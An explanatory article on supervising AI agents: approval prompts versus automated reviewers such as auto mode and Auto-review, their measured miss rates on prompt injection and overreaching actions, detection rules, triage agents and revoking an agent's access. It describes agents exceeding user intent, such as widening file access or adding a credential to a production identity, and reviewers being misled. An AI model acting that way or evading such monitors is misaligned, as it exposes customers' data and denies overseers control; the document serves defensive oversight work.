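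The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time writing out its reasoning. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason so that it can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes.

### The figures for Auto-review

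Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

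Auto-review interrupted a person for three of the 720 requests, all of which would have done so under manual approval. This is in line with OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review. OpenAI calls these figures illustrative, and the proportions depend on the sandbox and the work.

The reviewer approved 99% of what reached it, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and its rate is ambiguous in the same way. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a March 2026 sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely obstructs work people had allowed, but not whether those people had been careful.

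The researchers tested safety on prepared cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's intent and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three attack categories. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2%, though they consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer scored 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench, where one denial anywhere in a sequence of actions counted as a success. This is an easier standard than judging every action correctly.

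OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could also submit a request that looked harmless.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's tests and an independent one give very different error rates for auto mode. The independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for operations work, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how sensitive the system was. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. A language model judged each of the 253 changes the agent attempted, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 judgements.

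| Test | Actions | Harmful or unauthorised actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real actions that exceeded instructions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: all changes | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
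| Ji and colleagues: changes the classifier saw | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% and 81% figures are compatible. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side to test the hardest decisions, and they caution against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's. More than a third of the changes in their test never reached the classifier. Their result comes from a stress test of auto mode as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

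The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a general instruction to tidy up as permission for a specific destructive step. Similarly, Dana asked for a working export, which a classifier could mistake for consent to wider file access.

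Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their own tests. On 682 development tasks with a known potential harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On the 102 tasks with a harmful tool, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The comparison is rough because they used another company's model as the classifier and a different harness for the runs without approval, so the results don't measure the product that Anthropic ships.

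Anthropic has also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a second round, which included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test shows little about Anthropic's classifier, because the same generation of Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks with permission prompts bypassed. Auto-review appears to have made more difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

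### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

OpenAI argues that constant prompts weaken security because users who tire of them switch to Full Access, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. On this view, a person who faces three requests instead of 720 can give each one proper attention. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the argument, at least by showing that attention declines over a long run of prompts.

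*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests this more directly, with less encouraging results. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. For another group, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached.

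The group with fewer prompts spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with 8 (average total time divided by number of prompts), but it approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for the group that saw everything. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked. They received about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them.

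This is evidence that reducing the number of decisions doesn't by itself improve them. It isn't conclusive, because automated review is meant to relieve fatigue, and 18 prompts in a few minutes are unlikely to tire anyone. The participants weren't software professionals, nothing real was at stake, and the researcher recruited some of the third group later. The third group's rate also covers only the actions that its members' own rules sent to them.

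Others worry that automation removes people from decisions that matter. Automated review sends a person only the requests it refuses, so nobody notices a wrongly approved action until it causes trouble. Anthropic partly agrees. In its engineering post, it says that moving to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

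The disagreement depends largely on how people would have answered the approval prompts they no longer see. If Dana's colleagues would have refused only 5% of dangerous requests, the company loses little by switching to a classifier that blocks most of them, but it may be worse off if they would have refused 80%. Each company would need to measure the refusal rate for its own staff.

Data from real sessions gives some support to automation. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so the difference may not be due to the approval method.

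A lower rate of harm also wouldn't make the calls supervised. When the classifier allows a change to a storage rule, nobody at the company has decided that the affected accounts should have access, and an investigator has no approver to question. That is a good reason to keep a person involved in decisions to change access rights, even where a classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### How often public documents describe a checkpoint

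Keeping a person involved requires deciding in advance which tool calls must wait for approval and who may approve them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined whether public documents about agents explain these decisions. The 63 documents they coded were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a checkpoint as clearly present only if the document described a pause or review before a consequential action, and as partial if it made only a general statement that a human is "in the loop".

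| What the document explains | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Where a checkpoint comes | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

(One document was outside the scope of the last two questions.)

Shi and DiFranzo call the pattern the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because people can stop watching it, but the surrounding software then has to do the checking they used to do, and public documents describe that part least. Most mention review or approval but seldom specify when it happens, what evidence the reviewer gets or what follows a refusal. OpenAI's documentation for Auto-review does cover all three.

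The counts don't show how many deployed agents lack checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents that were rich in technical detail, and one person coded them. Many of the papers were about something other than checkpoints, and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish.

Their advice on where to put checkpoints is still useful. They reject asking for approval of every action, since people then approve out of habit. They would put checkpoints before changes that are serious or hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects someone other than the person who delegated it. The storage rule qualifies because the billing files concern customers. An engineer who reviews the change the next morning can restore the old rule, but that won't undo the disclosure if someone has already read the files.

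Dana's settings require approval at the right point, but they apply only to her sessions, and the scheduled run had a saved permission instead. The company could move the ask rule into its central settings so that it also covers scheduled runs. No one is available to approve the change during the scheduled run, so the harness would deny it at 2:14 a.m., and an engineer could decide on it in the morning with the list of twelve accounts in front of her.

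## Detecting and stopping misuse in the two modes

An ask rule holds back only the calls someone thought to include. To catch anything else, the security team must spot misuse in the logs and stop it. This is hard when the agent has valid rights. The scheduled run, for example, widened the storage rule with its own token and a saved permission, so no check failed. Whether such a change looks wrong depends on what the team compares it with, and the right comparison differs between supervised and autonomous calls.

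### What counts as suspicious in each mode

A supervised call follows a person's request and a person's decision to allow it. Dana allowed the change to the storage rule, but she had asked only for a repaired export. An analyst would check whether the repair needed wider access, whether someone in her job normally decides who can open billing files, and whether Dana herself answered. A mismatch could mean that she approved the change without reading it, that hostile text had misled the agent, or that an intruder was using her session.

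Nobody decided on an autonomous call, so the analyst has to compare it with the work the company assigned to the agent.

| What to compare | Supervised call | Autonomous call |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's request | The assigned task |
| Authority | The person's role | The rights the owner approved for the task |
| Timing | When the person was signed in | The schedule |
| Tools and destinations | Those the request needs | Those the task usually uses |
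| Rate | How many prompts a person could have read | The usual number of calls in a run |

The analyst also has less evidence about who is behind an autonomous call. Microsoft notes that agent identities can obtain tokens without the device, location and multi-factor sign-in signals that its access policies check for human users. Dana's approval has those signals because she signed in from a particular laptop, but the 2:14 a.m. change has none, so the analyst has to rely mainly on the agent's behaviour.

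Microsoft Entra sets a baseline for each agent's normal activity and flags an agent that signs in unusually often, tries to access resources it doesn't normally use, or is denied access to something it has no right to. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account already looks risky. As of May 2026, all of these detections ran offline, so they couldn't stop the activity that triggered them.

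A learned baseline can also miss misuse that happens regularly. If the scheduled run had widened the storage rule every night since March, the baseline would treat the change as normal. A written profile of the task avoids this, because the agent's owner has to state which tools and destinations the work needs. The company can then enforce part of the profile directly. Aaron Beardslee, a threat research manager quoted in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, lets his agents communicate only with specific targets on specific ports.

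The order of an agent's steps can also help detect misuse. *TraceAegis* (2025) reconstructs an agent's calls from gateway logs and checks them against the usual sequence and dependencies. In a technology company's internal attack exercise, it identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. The agent in that exercise followed a fixed five-stage workflow, but a repair agent's steps vary with the fault, so the method would probably raise more false alarms at Dana's company.

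Behaviour alone isn't always enough to identify misuse. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which studies how to find unapproved agents on company computers, ran an agent and an ordinary program that used the same script, shell and pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. The paper argues that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy. Behaviour doesn't distinguish the file store's two entries either, so the team needs the decision record to tell them apart.

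### Three detection rules

These rules assume that the team has already classed each call as supervised, autonomous or unknown.

```
RULE 1: approved action that doesn't fit the request
for each call that ran and changed data, code or access:
    if the class is supervised or unknown:
        if the request doesn't call for a change to this target:
            alert
    if the class is supervised:
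        if the approver's role doesn't cover this action:
            alert
```

```
RULE 2: unattended action outside the task
for each call that ran:
    if the class is autonomous or unknown:
        if the tool or destination isn't in the task's profile:
            alert
        if the run was scheduled and started outside its time window:
            alert
        if the run has attempted over 3 times its usual number of calls:
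            alert
```

```
RULE 3: change of access without a known human decision
for each call that ran and changed who can reach something:
    if the class is autonomous:
        alert, urgent
    if the class is unknown:
        alert, and look for the missing decision record
    if the class is supervised:
        add to the daily review
```

Rule 1 applies only its first check to unknown calls, because nobody can assess the role of an unidentified approver. Rule 2 treats unknown calls as autonomous. If it treated them as supervised, the rule would stop applying whenever an intruder deleted the decision records or a fault lost them. Rule 3 raises a separate alert for unknown calls, because a missing decision record for a change of access needs explaining even if the change is harmless.

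Suppose the profile for export repairs lists the job log, the customer fields that the export uses, the export script and the job itself. The four other calls in Dana's session, including the rerun whose class is unknown, then don't trigger rule 2. The change she approved triggers rule 1, because fixing an export doesn't obviously require wider file access, and rule 3 adds it to the daily review. The night-time change triggers rule 2 and an urgent alert under rule 3.

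The hardest test to implement is the one in rule 1 that checks whether a request calls for a change. The other tests compare fields, but this one requires a person or program to interpret a sentence. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes detectors that use explicit runtime signals from monitors that interpret an agent's actions in light of its goals. Rule 1 covers only calls that change something, which limits how many sentences need interpreting.

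### An agent that added a credential

Graeber staged a second Entra test for Red Canary, this time with an agent acting under its own identity. The agent, `Agent001`, belonged to a blueprint named "Dev Agent Identity Blueprint - NOT FOR PROD". `Agent001` added a client secret, which is a password for software, to a different blueprint used in production. Anyone with that secret could sign in as the production blueprint and obtain tokens for any agent created from it.

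| Time (7 May 2026, UTC) | Event | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 17:39:27 | The development blueprint signs in | Service principal sign-ins |
| 17:39:28 | `Agent001` receives a token | Service principal sign-ins |
| 17:41:25 | A request to add a secret arrives | Microsoft Graph activity |
| 17:42:24 | Entra records the new secret | Audit log |

The audit log records what changed, but not the IP address the request came from. It also has no field that directly identifies the matching request in the Graph log, so Graeber had to infer the match from the time and the agent's ID, and he warns that such inferences can be wrong. The Graph log records the address and the role that allowed the agent to make the change, `AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All`. A token identifier links the Graph record to the sign-in.

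The audit record gave `agentType` as `notAgentic`, although an agent had made the change. Graeber suggests that Microsoft hadn't finished the feature, which was still in preview. A rule that used this field to find agents in the audit log would have missed the change, so the team has to look up the object or use the sign-in log, which identified the agent correctly. The post also says the sign-in and the audit event were 56 seconds apart, but its timestamps are 2 minutes 56 seconds apart. A search limited to the minute before the audit event would have missed the sign-in.

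Graeber doesn't publish a formal rule, but his alert implies one:

1. Find audit events that add a credential to an agent blueprint.
2. Look up the account responsible, and alert if it is an agent identity.
3. Raise the severity if the blueprint isn't the agent's own parent.

The sample records are inconsistent on the third condition. In the audit log, the target is the production blueprint, but the address in the Graph request contains the ID listed in the sign-in log for the development blueprint, the agent's own parent. This may be an editing mistake in a staged example. In a real case, the responder would have to resolve the discrepancy before deleting a secret, because deleting the wrong one could cut off agents that are working properly.

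The most likely cause of a false alarm is an agent that the company has approved to replace expiring secrets. A developer could also trigger the rule while testing, and Graeber accepts temporary secrets for that purpose. He advises checking whether the request came from the agent's usual address and software, but both can change innocently when a team moves a server or updates a script. He gives no count of false alarms, but a company can estimate its own by running the rule over a few months of old audit logs.

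The agent signed in through Entra's autonomous flow, but the request came from PowerShell, a command-line tool, on a Mac. In a real incident, that could mean a person was typing commands with the agent's token. Without a harness log, the class is unknown, and under rule 3 an analyst would look for the decision record.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful calls are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 100,000 calls, 20,000 are autonomous, including eight of the harmful ones.

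| | All calls | Autonomous calls | Supervised calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Harmful calls | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| True alerts, on average | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| False alerts, about | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| False alerts per true alert, about | 111 | 28 | 444 |

If the team monitors both supervised and autonomous calls, fewer than 1% of its alerts are for harmful calls. At five minutes an alert, reviewing them all would take analysts 84 hours a day. Monitoring only the autonomous calls reduces this to about 17 hours and still catches 7.2 of the 10 harmful calls on average. But it misses the two harmful supervised calls, which may be the most serious, since an intruder using an administrator's session can approve whatever the agent proposes.

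A narrower rule can cover part of that gap. If 400 of the supervised calls change who has access, and the two harmful ones are among them, checking only those 400 adds about four false alerts a day and catches 1.8 harmful calls on average. This is a better tradeoff than checking all 80,000, but the rule misses harmful calls that don't change access.

The detector's false-alarm rate matters more than its catch rate here. For half of the alerts on autonomous calls to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 2,800. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add less than one true alert a day.

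The share of alerts that are false alarms varies widely in practice. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which it approached 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. The hypothetical detector is near the high end of that range.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measures how many attacks a detector finds within a fixed number of false alarms, because analysts can read only so many alerts. In a simulation of a large company's systems with 26 types of attack, rules that matched known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale kept only the highest-ranked alerts, allowing up to 100 false alarms a day, the rules found 1%. A method that combined signals about the same person or program, and gave less weight to rules that fired often, found 49% within ten false alarms a day.

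The same weighting would suit rule 2. Alerts about a nightly job that always exceeds its usual number of calls soon stop being informative, but the first change to a storage rule in six months deserves attention. The workload still grows with the company. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one of his better methods found 32% of the attacks, down from 62%, with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

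### Giving the alerts to a triage agent

Some companies use a second agent to examine alerts before analysts do. At OpenAI, when endpoint security software flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the harness logs around the event, including the original request. Its analysis then goes to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

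For supervised calls, this automates the comparison in rule 1, because the triage agent can read Dana's request alongside the action. But OpenAI's post gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the agent dismisses a real problem.

Anthropic reports that about one alert in three was a false positive before it introduced CLUE, its tool for checking alerts against internal documents, code and staff messages, and that the share has since fallen to 7%. If CLUE closed no real alerts and the mix of incoming alerts stayed the same, it must have removed about 85% of the false ones. The one-in-three and 7% figures are shares of alerts, so they aren't comparable with the 1% of calls that the invented detector wrongly flags. Anthropic is still working out how to measure how often CLUE misses something an analyst would have caught.

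Researchers have measured missed attacks directly. Canale put a language model at the end of his simulated system. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity and had language-model agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on smaller sets of alerts.

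| Test | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Canale, model reviews every alert | 12–17 of 39 detected | About 90% removed |
| Canale, fixed policy limits the model | 0 of 127 detected, then 4 in new simulations | 5.8 a day, down from 17.8 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common approaches | 40.4–70.2% of attack alerts | 8.5–14.0% of all alerts escalated, true or false |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | 3.1% of attack alerts | 18.4% of all alerts escalated, true or false |
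| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 kept |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 on a second set | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 kept |

Half of the alerts in the larger set were real, a much higher share than in most security queues, so the reassuring results in the last two rows may not hold there. One miss in five is also weak evidence of GPT-5's true miss rate.

The 3.1% should also be read with caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' sample came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The sample therefore can't show how well the new design handles rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity, as rule 1 would. The five common approaches look worse by this comparison, since they dismissed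 many alerts that escalating by rule would have kept.

When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing meant nothing had happened. Agent logs often have gaps. If the harness lost the decision record for the 2:14 a.m. change, a triage agent might search for it, find nothing and close the alert. The company should instruct the triage agent to escalate when an expected record is missing.

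Asking the same model to check its answer didn't help much either. One self-checking approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. Tsegai and colleagues instead had a separate agent challenge each decision and a third agent judge between the two, and they required stronger evidence before closing an alert.

Canale limited the model with a fixed policy that sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when its stated confidence is high. In the first three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's assessment. The complete system still found only 17% of attacks of types its rules hadn't been tuned for, and a triage agent can't catch an attack that never raised an alert.

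If the model from the first row performed as well on the invented autonomous calls, it would reduce the 200 false alerts to about 20 but keep only four or five of the 7.2 true ones. This estimate is speculative because none of these tests covered misuse of a company's own agents, but it shows how shortening the queue could mean missing real misuse. At Dana's company, a sensible policy would send every autonomous change to access rights directly to a person and let the triage agent close alerts about unusual reads or busy nights.

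### Stopping a run and revoking its access

Once an alert turns out to be real, the responder has to stop the agent and revoke its access. OpenAI's enterprise guide treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose that at 2:20 a.m. an analyst opens the alert about the scheduled run, `wf-204`. The run is still active, and the agent has already restarted the export. The run's token, `tk-81`, is valid until 3:13:58.

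| Action | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop `wf-204` | New calls from this run's harness | The token, the restarted export, a subagent running elsewhere, tomorrow's run |
| Disable schedule `sch-9` | Future runs from this schedule | The current run and its token |
| Block new tokens for `ops-agent` | Renewal of its access | Tokens it already holds |
| Revoke `tk-81` | Its use in systems that check for revocation | Its use in other systems until 3:13:58 |
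| Restore the old storage rule | New access by the twelve accounts | Any copies they have already made |

The restarted export is the easiest to overlook. It runs under the scheduler's own account, so nothing the analyst does to `ops-agent` affects it. If the agent edited the script during the run, the analyst should also stop the export job and compare the script with its last approved version. A subagent with its own token must be stopped separately too, and the run identifier helps find it.

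The analyst should usually stop the run before revoking the agent's token. An agent that loses its token partway through a run sees only a failed call and may try another route, much as the models that Yang and colleagues tested moved to more powerful tools after temporary faults. Once the run has stopped, the analyst should revoke the token within minutes, in case something outside the run has a copy.

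How much to revoke depends on the cause. OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest affected authority. If the cause was just a badly worded instruction in Tomas's schedule, removing only `rules.write` would let the agent keep repairing exports. If hostile text in a job log might have redirected the agent, all of its rights are suspect until someone finds the text.

Entra has similar gaps. Microsoft says an administrator can disable a risky agent to prevent all sign-ins across Entra and connected applications, but that doesn't establish that every token the agent already holds stops working. Confirming that an agent is compromised raises its risk level to high, but this blocks access only if the company has set up a policy to do so.

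Such a policy may also cover only one of the two modes. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, from Entradiff, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that policies aimed at agent identities don't apply to on-behalf-of traffic, because the user is the subject of those tokens. A policy that blocked `ops-agent` could therefore stop the scheduled run while the agent kept working for Dana. The responder would also have to restrict the users the agent acts for, or disable the agent itself.

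In Red Canary's case, disabling `Agent001` alone would leave the new secret in place, and anyone who held it could still sign in as the production blueprint. Graeber therefore removes the secret, disables the agent and takes away the role that allowed the change. He also searches for sign-ins that used the secret, since each could have produced tokens for other agents.

The company could automate some of this. OpenAI would limit automatic response to containment steps the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Pausing `wf-204` and its schedule is a good candidate for automation, because a false alarm would only delay an export. Restoring the storage rule automatically is riskier, because one of the twelve accounts may need the files for a legitimate job.

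False alarms do more harm in supervised work. *Detecting Shadow AI* says that when employees must acknowledge notices, false alarms interrupt people who did nothing wrong, and they soon stop trusting a detector that does this often. If the system cut off Dana's session whenever rule 1 fired, she would look for a way around it. An analyst should normally contact her first, by telephone in case an intruder controls her account. But if billing files are already leaving the company, the analyst should end the session without waiting to reach her.

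The company also needs to decide in advance who can restart the agent. According to Entradiff, an agent's sponsor in Entra can disable the agent, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. This suits an emergency, because more people can stop the agent than restart it.

OpenAI advises practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy. At Dana's company, a useful drill would be to start a harmless scheduled run, stop it, revoke its token and then try the token on the file store, the customer database and every other system the agent uses. Any system that still accepts the token needs a shorter token lifetime or a way to detect revocations.
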